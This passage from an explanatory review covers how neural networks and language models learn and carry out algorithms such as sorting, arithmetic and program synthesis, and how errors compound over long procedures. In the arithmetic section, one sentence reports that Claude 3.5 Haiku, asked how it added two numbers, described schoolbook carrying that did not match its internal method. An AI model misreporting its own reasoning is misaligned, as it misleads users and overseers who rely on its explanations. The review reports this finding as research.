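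The team then ablated the second layer's attention. Some networks still sorted perfectly, but the accuracy of nearly all the others fell to about zero. So the networks had learned two kinds of solution, one that needs a single stage of attention and one that needs two. The two-stage networks went on to sort much longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage ones failed.

The gaps between neighbouring numbers explain this result. If 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 256, the average gap in the sorted list is about 15. With 128 numbers it is about 2, and with all 256 it is exactly 1. To choose the next number, a single-stage network spreads its attention over several candidates of similar size, and later parts of the network then pick the right one. This works when the numbers are far apart but fails when they are consecutive, even if the list is short. The numbers in a random list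 of 16 are almost never consecutive, so the network's measured accuracy on them was perfect.

In two-stage networks, the first layer handles most of the small gaps and the second handles larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also found signs that the first layer gives the second a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. When they forced the first layer to attend to some larger number, the second layer usually chose a number between the current one and the larger one. At typical gaps, the first layer attended most to the correct number about 86 percent of the time and the second about 99.5 percent.

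Small differences in the initial weights determined which solution emerged. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 percent of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100 percent, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. Such differences could also explain the variation that Zhou and colleagues saw between training runs on addition, although nobody has shown that they do.

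The pattern reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, with single-stage networks doing better on longer lists. The two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes more common as lists grow. The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. How well either kind of solution works on longer inputs depends on whether those inputs more often contain the cases it handles poorly.

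Simplicity, in the sense of fewer stages of attention, therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation. A network with one stage of attention isn't necessarily a short program, because it can still need a long list of special cases to sort out its candidates. The program that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted for sorting also attends just once, to the smallest number above the current one, and the network it came from did generalise. That network may have generalised because it trained on lists of many lengths up to 50, where small gaps are more common. The Occam bound covers only inputs like those in training, so it doesn't rule out a short program that fails on longer lists.

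### A repeated step that wears out

Some looped transformers can follow chains of relations longer than any in training, but they fail when the chains get too long. Liang and colleagues looked for the step these networks repeat and the reason it eventually fails. Each input was a starting entity followed by a list of relations. Training inputs had at most 11 relations, and the networks learned only from final answers.

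One network, built like those in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, stores the current entity at the position where it will give its answer. In each loop, attention at that position moves to the next relation in the list, and the network applies that relation to the entity. Activation patching confirmed this. When researchers replaced the stored entity with one from another example, the network applied the next relation in the original list to the new entity, even at steps beyond the training range.

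For this to work, the network has to keep track of which relations it has already used. Liang and colleagues found that a relation's vector shifts in a consistent direction once the network has used it. When they gave an unused relation the vector it would have after use, the network skipped it. At the 14th relation, this cut the step's accuracy to 9.4 percent. Undoing the shift along that one direction restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, the same as without intervention, while a random shift of equal size had no effect.

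The signal fades in longer chains. Its strength stays near 28 (in the network's internal units) up to the 15th relation, then drops to 16 by the 21st and 9 by the 23rd. The stored entity also deteriorates. In inputs of 30 tokens, the network got only 5.5 percent of steps 12 to 19 right. When the team replaced its stored state with the one from a 20-token version of the same chain, accuracy rose to 83.6 percent. The network still had the right rule for a single step, but its stored state had become unusable.

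Another network followed Kohli and colleagues' design, which receives the input only once. It passes entities along the sequence, working out each from the one before. Here too, a correct value could become unusable. After several more loops, the researchers could still read one early entity from the network's activations 97 percent of the time, but the score for the next step had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Shifting the activations along a single direction restored the score. A network therefore can't always compute with a value that researchers can read from its activations, and a study that only reads activations without intervening could miss this.

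These results help interpret failures on long inputs. The networks learned a reusable step, so they didn't fail because they had merely memorized a lookup table. But the tick marks and stored state that keep the loop going are as much a part of the procedure as the step is, and the networks learned them only well enough for chains somewhat longer than those in training.

On other tasks the networks may not follow the intended steps. One task was to multiply a running value by each new number and add 1, modulo a fixed number. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 reduces the 50 possible values to five, so most of the information about earlier values is lost. Networks often gave correct answers on long inputs of this kind, although the team could barely find the early intermediate values inside them. The networks generalised less often modulo a prime, where only multiplying by zero loses information,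 so an easier route to the answer seems to have helped.

### Arithmetic in language models

All these networks were small and learned a single task. Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with thousands of other skills, and the mechanisms researchers have found in them are less tidy. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models answer short arithmetic questions in a single pass. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. A small share of the neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For 47 + 85, one neuron might boost answers between 125 and 140 and another might boost answers ending in 2, so that 132 is the only answer boosted by both.

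In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models use a more orderly method. The models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles for remainders, and add two-digit numbers with a version of the Clock, according to their paper. The same year, Anthropic researchers described something in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit from a learned table of digit pairs. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying.

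The choice between "many heuristics" and "one algorithm" depends partly on how researchers group the neurons, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every tenth number can be described as a heuristic on its own or as part of a circle with its neighbours. More importantly, none of these mechanisms has a loop that moves from column to column. They add short numbers in one pass, and there is no reason to expect them to work on numbers of arbitrary length.

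### Deep learning as a search for programs

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* draws a much broader conclusion from cases like modular addition. It argues that deep learning works because it is a tractable version of what Solomonoff's method does in principle, which is to search a very wide space of programs and favour simple ones. As further evidence, Furman cites image classifiers in which detectors for wheels and windows feed into a detector for cars, and a 2017 experiment in which the same network generalised well from correctly labelled images but could also memorise random labels. The experiment is consistent with training favouring short programs, because real images have regularities that a short program can exploit and random labels have none.

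In the essay, Furman acknowledges two gaps. First, nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. The weights could change gradually from a setting that runs one program to a setting that runs another, with no obvious point where the first becomes the second. Second, nobody knows how gradient descent could find short programs without the exponential amount of computation needed to search for them. Furman hopes that singular learning theory will help with both. This branch of mathematics studies, among other things, directions in which the weights can change without affecting the network's output. A network with many such directions is effectively smaller than its number of weights suggests.

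One of several objections in the comments comes from Artemy, who thinks Furman's claim is about simple functions rather than programs, because a lookup table for modular addition and the trigonometric procedure give the same answers if they compute the same function. Furman replies that two settings of the weights may compute the same function and still respond differently to the next training step. The grokking experiments support this reply, at least on the training pairs, where both solutions were essentially perfect and weight decay still moved the network from one to the other.

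A reader with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab found the thesis close to trivial, since fitting a curve is already a way of finding a program. Furman answers that fitting a polynomial searches a narrow class that a person has chosen, whereas neural networks search a nearly universal class and still generalise. That claim is substantive, but it makes it harder to explain Artemy's point that generalisation depends a great deal on architecture and training data. A universal preference for simple programs wouldn't lead one to expect this dependence. In the experiments on addition, for example, changing only the position codes can turn complete failure into near-perfect accuracy.

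Another commenter recalls an experiment in which a network had to combine the answers to k simple image questions by parity. When trained only on the combined answer, the network stopped learning at around k = 4, but when also given the answers to the separate questions, it could learn the task up to k = 20. Furman accepts this kind of limit and adds a stronger one. A network's weights can store a pseudorandom number generator, which is a short program, but no training method that runs in a reasonable time could find it from examples, because such a method would break modern cryptography. So gradient descent can't simply be selecting the shortest program.

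The most common objection is that the insides of most networks look like a mess. Furman replies that a games console would look like a mess too if someone studied it one transistor at a time, even though it runs programs. Multiplication modulo a prime provides at least one good example. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned it found a jumble of all frequencies and no clear procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the jumble came from the method of analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed that the network uses a few clean frequencies, as networks do for addition.

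But this reply can excuse any failure to find a program, much as the appeal to competence can excuse any wrong answer. It is much more convincing when someone later finds the hidden order, as happened with multiplication, than when nobody has. The evidence from inside networks supports a narrower claim than Furman's. Gradient descent can find short latent programs for small, well-defined tasks, and networks that run such programs often do well on longer inputs. But gradient descent doesn't find them reliably, since the initial weights alone can determine which of two sorting methods a network learns. Nobody has yet measured how simple the programs inside a large language model are.

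## Experiments with systems that write out the program

A learner can write a procedure as code instead of holding it in its weights. Such systems propose a program, run it on the examples and keep it if the outputs match. Suppose the examples pair January with jan, February with feb and March with mar. A system might propose "take the first three letters in lower case", check it on the three pairs and then run it on April. An ordinary interpreter executes the program, so errors don't build up over a long input as they do in a looped transformer.

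The hard part is finding the program. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) separates this into a search problem, finding programs that fit the examples, and a ranking problem, choosing among them. "Take the second word" and "take the last word" both extract the surname from Frank Miller, but from Laura Jane Jones the first returns Jane and the second returns Jones. A common solution is to choose the shortest program that fits.

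### Restricted languages and learned guidance

Early systems kept the search manageable by using a small language designed for one kind of task. The best known is FlashFill, which Sumit Gulwani described in 2011 and Microsoft built into Excel. A user types a few examples of how a column should look, and FlashFill completes the rest. Its programs mostly extract pieces of text, alter them and join them, so FlashFill can search for each piece of the output separately. One similar language has about 30 million expressions for a single piece, so searching for two pieces at once would mean considering 900 trillion pairs.

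DeepCoder added a neural network to guide the search. Its language has functions for lists of numbers, such as sorting, reversing and filtering. One of its example programs keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. The outputs give clues to these steps because they are all negative, divisible by 4 and in descending order. Balog and colleagues trained the network on generated programs to estimate from such clues how likely each of 34 functions and operations was to appear in the program. The search tried the likely ones first and added others only if it failed, so a bad estimate slowed the search but didn't rule out the right program.

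Choosing from 34 options at each of four steps gives about 1.3 million possible sequences. Considering only the eight most likely options reduces this to about 4,100. Balog and colleagues report that guidance made the search at least ten times faster, which was enough to solve problems like the easiest ones on programming competition websites.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends its own language by storing pieces of code that recur in its solutions as new functions in a library. Once a six-step routine is in the library, the search can add it to a program with one choice instead of six. Still, none of these systems can find a program that its starting language can't express.

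### Code against direct prediction

In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) made the first direct comparison of explicit and latent programs on real tasks. They trained one network to write a program from four examples, and another to read the same examples and write each new output directly. They tested both networks on 205 tasks from Excel spreadsheets, giving credit for a task only if all six new outputs were right.

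The best program-writing network solved 92 percent of the tasks, compared with 34 percent for the previous best neural network that wrote programs. It also did better than the network that predicted outputs directly, though Devlin and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on how the systems are scored. Requiring six correct outputs favours code, since a correct program gets them all right, while a direct predictor must get each one right separately. If it made independent errors on 10 percent of outputs, it would get full credit for only 53 percent of tasks. Writing code also lets the system test a program on the four examples and discard it if it fails.

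Requiring a program to fit every example perfectly can also rule out the correct program, because the correct program won't reproduce a typo in an example. With typos added to the examples, the network that wrote programs still solved 80 percent of the tasks, but a hand-built system in the style of FlashFill fell to 6 percent.

The same year, Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017) examined in *Neural Program Meta-Induction* how the best method depends on the number of examples. All four of their methods use latent programs, so the results don't show how well systems that write out code perform. The tasks came from Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and places markers.

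| Examples of the new task | Best method | Practice needed on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | A network that has practised on many tasks and reads the new examples as input | 100,000 or more tasks, with at least 5 examples each |
| 20 to 100 | The same network, trained further on the new examples | The same |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | A network trained on a related task, then on the new one | At least one task, with 1,000 or more examples |
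| Over 10,000 | A network trained only on the new task | None |

A network could learn a new task from a handful of examples, but only after training on a great many other tasks. The main version was trained on a million tasks, and accuracy was considerably lower with 100,000. When thousands of examples of the new task were available, starting from random weights worked better than starting from the pretrained ones.

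*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison of code and direct prediction. It uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles published by François Chollet in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then produce the output for a new input. The rule can involve counting, symmetry or objects that fall until they hit something.

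Both models started from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The team wrote Python solutions to up to 160 puzzles and used a language model to recombine them into as many as 400,000 new puzzles. One model learned to write the code behind a puzzle, and the other to produce the output grid. For each test puzzle, the code-writing model generated up to 20,000 programs, and the team kept those that fitted the examples.

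| Method | Puzzles solved in two tries |
|---|---|
| Code | 38% |
| Direct prediction | 29% |
| Direct prediction, with extra training on each puzzle and reranking of the answers | 43% |
| Code, with direct prediction as a fallback | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

In Li and colleagues' first experiments, the model that wrote code and the model that predicted outputs directly mostly solved different puzzles. Models of the same kind solved similar puzzles even when they started from different random weights, so the difference wasn't due to chance. Writing code worked better for exact operations such as counting and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods should converge with unlimited training data, since a large enough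 network can approximate either one. The difference is therefore in what is easy to learn with each method from limited data.

The code model also needed a search that took a lot of compute. With only a few hundred programs per puzzle, it solved 4 percent of a private test set, compared with 18 percent for direct prediction. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's public competition, describes a similar split. The best entries that used only one of the two methods scored around 40 percent, and all the top entries combined them.

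Larger models soon beat these scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on a held-back set of the original kind of puzzle, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Research has since moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes search, refinement and adaptation during puzzle solving as increasingly important, even when the underlying model is learned. The comparison by Li and colleagues is still useful because it used the same data and network for the methods it compared.

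### Two hundred examples and five programs

Singhal and colleagues also had a language model write Python, but without training it for the purpose. They gave it 100 labelled examples and asked for a concise function that explains them. They collected up to five programs, ran each on another 100 labelled examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors. They did not give the model the results of this check.

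They tested the method on 13 yes-or-no tasks with inputs of length 100. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy on new inputs. The networks are small language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, trained on the same 200 examples, and the table gives the best result from six versions. "Tools" means that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could run code while it worked.

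| Task | Trained networks | GPT-5 answers directly, with tools | GPT-5 writes code, no tools | GPT-5 writes code, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first half | 51.3 | 88 | 51.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 hidden positions | 54.3 | 75 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 hidden positions | 51.3 | 79 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Contains 001111111 | 61.5 | 51 | 78.4 | 100 |
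| Contains 10101010 | 59.4 | 51 | 64.7 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 51.6 | 91 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Matched brackets of two types | 52.7 | 59 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Parity after one step of a cellular automaton | 50.8 | 46 | 50.2 | 100 |
| Prime number | 58.9 | 62 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Prime number after adding 47 | 60.3 | 56 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Graph with many separate parts | 65.7 | 51 | 51.0 | 96.9 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.2 | 46 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

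GPT-5 with tools wrote a perfect program for ten of the tasks. The same model did much worse when it had to answer each question itself, even with the same tools and all 200 examples in its prompt. Its direct answers took about 54 seconds each, while the finished program took about 0.2 seconds.

The networks still did poorly with more training data. Singhal and colleagues trained one with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of each of three tasks. At length 100 it fitted its training examples perfectly, but on new inputs it got only 50.7 percent right for the task with ten hidden positions, 50.4 percent for the cellular automaton and 59.9 percent for primes. At length 20 it reached 99.9 percent accuracy on the automaton task, but there are only about a million strings of that length, so the training examples covered nearly a tenth of them.

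In a separate test, the team trained on 200 examples of length 10 and tested on lengths of up to 100. The networks' accuracy fell towards 50 percent as the inputs grew, while the programs for pattern matching and for three hidden positions stayed perfectly accurate. Only 11 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings contain the pattern 10101010, for example. A program that listed those 11 strings would fit every training example but fail on longer inputs. The rule "contains 10101010" is shorter and works at every length, so a preference for concise code favours the general solution here.

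Code had no such advantage on five ordinary data sets covering incomes, mushrooms, diabetes, pulsars and chess positions. It scored highest on mushrooms, at 72.2 percent, and was within two percentage points of the best standard method on the other four. A person's income probably follows no short, exact rule, so writing out a program offers little advantage over fitting a function.

### What the model already knew

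Comparing 200 examples with 100,000 leaves out the data the language model was trained on beforehand. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 200 labels carry at most 200 bits, while a 100-character program takes up 700 bits. With 200 examples, the Occam bound gives no guarantee on the three tasks for which Singhal and colleagues calculated it, but the system solved all three perfectly. The shortness of the programs can't explain this by itself, so most of the information must have come from the model.

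For ten hidden positions, we can roughly separate what the labels contributed from what the model contributed. Identifying ten positions out of 100 takes about 44 bits of information, which 100 labels can easily supply. The idea that the answer might be a parity came from the model. In one recorded run, it then treated the examples as linear equations modulo 2 and solved them, which is the fast method described earlier.

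The model contributed even more to the program for primes. It began with simple rules about digits, moved on to remainders and finally tried the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast test for large primes. The labels don't describe this test; the model only needed them to recognize that the numbers labelled yes were the primes.

The task with 47 added shows how much this familiarity matters. Accuracy fell from 100 to 80.6 percent, even though the correct program is only a few characters longer and specifying one of a hundred possible shifts takes fewer than seven bits. Across five wordings of the prompt, accuracy ranged from 77.9 to 86.7 percent, so the system did not reliably find the rule with any of them.

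Singhal and colleagues take the 80.6 percent as a sign that the system often discovers a transferable structure, but its programs may instead be checking a few remainders. If x + 47 is a large prime, x can't leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and each other small prime likewise rules out one remainder. If the shifted numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as the numbers in the ordinary prime task do, a program that checks only the remainders for the primes from 3 to 19 gets about 79 percent right, without containing a primality test or the number 47. Checking only the remainder for 3 gives 67 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved the ordinary prime task perfectly, scored 68.1 percent on the shifted one.

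The cellular automaton provides better evidence that the method can find unfamiliar rules. Each bit changes according to its neighbours, and the label is the parity of the resulting string. The same label can be computed more simply by counting the places where a 0 is directly followed by a 1, adding the last bit and taking the parity. This exact rule probably appears in few texts, so the model had to assemble it from familiar parts. GPT-5 with tools tried simple parities, then searched through combinations of features such as the end bits and the number of changes from 0 to 1, and found a rule that fitted perfectly. It did this with 200 examples in total but failed with 100, and Gemini scored only 52.9 percent even with 200.

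SHA-256, a function widely used in computer security, scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one bit alters about half of the output. A program for this task is short because Python includes the function. The model's training data surely covered SHA-256, and the check would have confirmed the right program at once if the model had proposed it. But the model would have had to guess, because nothing in the examples suggests SHA-256 and a program that is almost right does no better than a random one.

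The figure of five programs is also misleading. With tools, GPT-5 can test many ideas before it submits a program, and without them it scored 50.4 percent on the ten hidden positions. Much of the search therefore took place before each submission, and nobody counted those attempts. The experiments support the view that a strong existing model may need few examples of a rule built from concepts it has already learned, but they don't show that learning an algorithm from scratch takes so little data.

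### Asking questions with an overconfident prior

In CodeARC, a benchmark that Anjiang Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model can run a hidden Python function on inputs of its choice and must then write a function that behaves the same way. The 1,114 functions range from 2 to 74 lines. The benchmark hides their names, but they come from public collections of programming problems, so models may have seen many of them in training.

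Chan and Cotterell tested their method for choosing questions, described earlier, on this benchmark. A language model supplied 64 programs, and the method asked about whichever of 64 inputs should best narrow them down. It stopped when one group of programs that agreed on all 64 inputs held more than half of the weight. They compared it with an agent in which the same language model decides what to ask and when to stop. Each could see up to 30 examples, and the results below are for runs that began with one.

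| Model | Agent, correct | New method, correct | New method settled on a wrong program | No program fitted the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 13% | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 13% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15% | 23% | 52% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 25% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 6% | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Ministral, 8B | 24% | 17% | 42% | 40% |

The method improved five of the six models and made Ministral worse. The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 in runs that began with ten examples. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters needed 10.5 fewer examples on average. These are small models by current standards, so their low scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

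The main weakness was that the language model was overconfident as a prior. If its probabilities were well calibrated, a group with 80 percent of the weight would be correct about 80 percent of the time. In every model, the leading group was correct far less often than its weight implied. As a result, the method often stopped too early. Runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, out of the 30 allowed. Most of those programs were wrong, and further questions might have revealed the errors.

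Choosing better questions saved only about one example per run and made little difference to accuracy, even though the chosen questions were each guaranteed to provide 0.70 to 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.34 to 0.52 for random ones. Accuracy depended more on whether the model had written a correct program at all. In tests on three of the models, accuracy was still rising when the number of programs reached 256.

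Asking the questions helped. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 34 percent right with Chan and Cotterell's method. It got 22 percent right when they asked no questions and instead sampled 112 programs, about as many as the method uses, and returned one from the largest group that fitted the starting example.

### Searching for better programs

Some systems search for a program that performs well on a measurable task, without any correct outputs to copy. In evolutionary program search, a language model proposes changes to existing programs, a computer scores the new versions, and the best ones are changed further. The total computation depends on the number of programs and the computation needed to score each one. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, sampled about a million programs. *BRAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that more recent systems still use around a hundred evaluations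 per run.

That is too many evaluations when each one requires training a model. BRAPO tries to use only ten, including one for the starting program. Several language-model agents each propose a reason why the current best program isn't better, and predict the results of small experiments that need little compute. The system runs these experiments, gives more weight to the explanations whose predictions were more accurate, and lets the agents revise their ideas. It then runs one full evaluation on the most promising new program.

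Yu and colleagues tried this on two optimisation problems and two model-training problems, with three searches for each. After ten full evaluations, BRAPO had the best average score on all four. To predict Wikipedia text, for example, its best programs needed an average of 1.548 bits per byte, compared with 1.599 and 1.628 for two other recent systems. But the ten evaluations don't include BRAPO's small experiments, so it used fewer full evaluations but not necessarily less computing overall.

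A program that scores well on a fixed set of problems may still do poorly on others, because a search that tries thousands of programs can find one that happens to suit the problems it was scored on.

### Programs that fit but fail

Code is easier to inspect than a network's weights, but a program can fit every example and still be wrong. In the ARC experiments, about 9 percent of the programs that reproduced all the examples in a puzzle gave a wrong answer on the test. About half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs agreed on the right answer, so a majority vote would correct them. When Singhal and colleagues used only ten examples, their system found programs that fitted all its training examples on each of three tasks, but none did better than guessing.

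Testing on held-out examples detects programs that fail often more reliably than programs that fail rarely. A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs has a 37 percent chance of passing tests on 100 random inputs. Only a proof can rule out such faults for inputs of every length.

A correct program can also be too slow to use. The simplest primality test tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root. A ten-digit number needs at most 100,000 divisions, but a 100-digit number can need 10^50, which would take about 3 × 10^33 years at a billion per second. Someone who learned this program from ten-digit examples would have the right rule but couldn't use it on much longer inputs. The Miller–Rabin test is fast enough, but in its usual form it relies on randomly chosen numbers and has a tiny chance of calling a composite number prime.

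Singhal and colleagues run programs with a time limit, as do Chan and Cotterell, so a correct but slow program can lose to a fast, incorrect one.

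## How deployed language models carry out long algorithms

Most commercial language models can state the schoolbook method of addition and write a program that adds, but many still make mistakes when they carry out the method in text on long numbers. Stating an algorithm, executing it and writing code for it are separate abilities. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without the model's name and date, the amount of reasoning it could write before answering, and whether it could run code. The amount of reasoning matters a great deal because developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

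### Sums of up to 100 digits

In the Google study *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues tested six models on addition, one of them both with and without the ability to run code. They gave the models one sum per prompt, with instructions to write only the answer. Each model got 10,000 sums, with 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They don't report how much hidden reasoning the models could do before answering.

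Without code, accuracy fell as the numbers grew, though not steadily. Most models got a noticeable share of sums wrong even at 20 digits. GPT-5's accuracy ranged from about 70 to 100 percent, depending on the length of the numbers.

Most of the wrong answers came from misaligned digits or failed carries. When the digits are misaligned, at least the first digits of the answer match the sum of the shifted numbers. If a model shifts 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456, its answer begins with 567900, but the true sum is 679,011. Carries failed in borderline cases, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. For 34 + 15 the model might write a number in the fifties, and for 34 + 16 one in the forties. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to anticipate these carries.

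| Model | Wrong answers due to misaligned digits or failed carries | More common of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Failed carries |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misaligned digits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misaligned digits |

Tokenization explains only some of the misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so the last group is shorter unless the number's length is a multiple of three. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the last group was full. But the models that tokenize each digit separately, apparently including Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to misalign numbers more often overall.

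The failed carries looked more like random errors. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and counted how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to those expected if the model had the same small chance of failing at every close carry. The match was best for Gemma 3 27B, while several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry. This pattern suggests an unreliable procedure more than a missing rule, but it doesn't identify the procedure. Studies of other language models found heuristics inside them with no loop over columns.

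### Multiplication in newer models

Language models multiply much better when they write out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.5, reports that without written reasoning, most models get over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but even leading models cannot do five-digit multiplication. This would be expected if the number of layers limits how much work a model can do before it starts its answer.

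An informal test suggests rapid progress. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) gave dozens of models seven multiplication problems, five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The page doesn't list their reasoning settings or say whether they had tools. Five correct answers to the one nine-digit problem are also compatible with a true success rate of only 55 percent. That product probably appears in the training data, too, because the digits of both factors are in consecutive order.

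In May 2025 no model had solved the nine-digit problem, but this comparison is unreliable because the program that checked the answers had rounded the correct answer and so may have rejected an exact one.

Arithmetic in base 7 uses the same methods as ordinary arithmetic, but models will have seen far fewer worked examples of it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) tested older reasoning models on it. R1-14B, a small model related to DeepSeek-R1, solved 14 percent of six-digit multiplications in base 7 on its first attempt and 84 percent within 32 attempts. If the model had a 14 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 99 percent within 32. Some problems must therefore be much harder for it than others, and trying again helps less with those.

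### How errors compound

Suppose that a procedure has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake spoils the answer. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. It falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

For p = 0.999, this is about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success is 50% likely | Steps at which success is 99% likely |
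|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 693,147 | 10,050 |

People often cite this formula as a reason language models can't do long tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that it also implies that small gains in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. Raising accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent looks negligible in a test of single steps, but it makes the model reliable for tasks ten times as long.

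The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

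Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. This happened even though the test counted only whether the model had updated the latest total correctly. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, but increasing size did not reduce the effect of errors in the history. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but became less accurate as the team added errors.

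A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue text the way it began, and text with many mistakes usually goes on to contain more. Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models don't see their reasoning from previous turns, and the reasoning they wrote didn't refer to their old answers. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

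Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. The table shows how many numbers several 2025 reasoning models could look up and add in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. The last column gives the implied error rate, assuming errors are independent.

| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
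|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These figures slightly overstate how well the models carry out long algorithms. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model can add them in small groups and then combine the subtotals. It can't do this with a procedure in which every step needs the previous result.

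Models also fail on long procedures by stopping early, which the formula doesn't account for. In May 2026, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* compared procedures of 5 and 95 steps. On the longer procedures, the share of answers with the right number of steps was 57 percentage points lower for DS-7 and 54 points lower for QW-4, both small models, mostly because they left steps out. Even among answers that seemed to have the right number of steps, only 36.9 percent had every step correct.

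### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

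| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 6 × 10^(−15) |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 10^(−456) |

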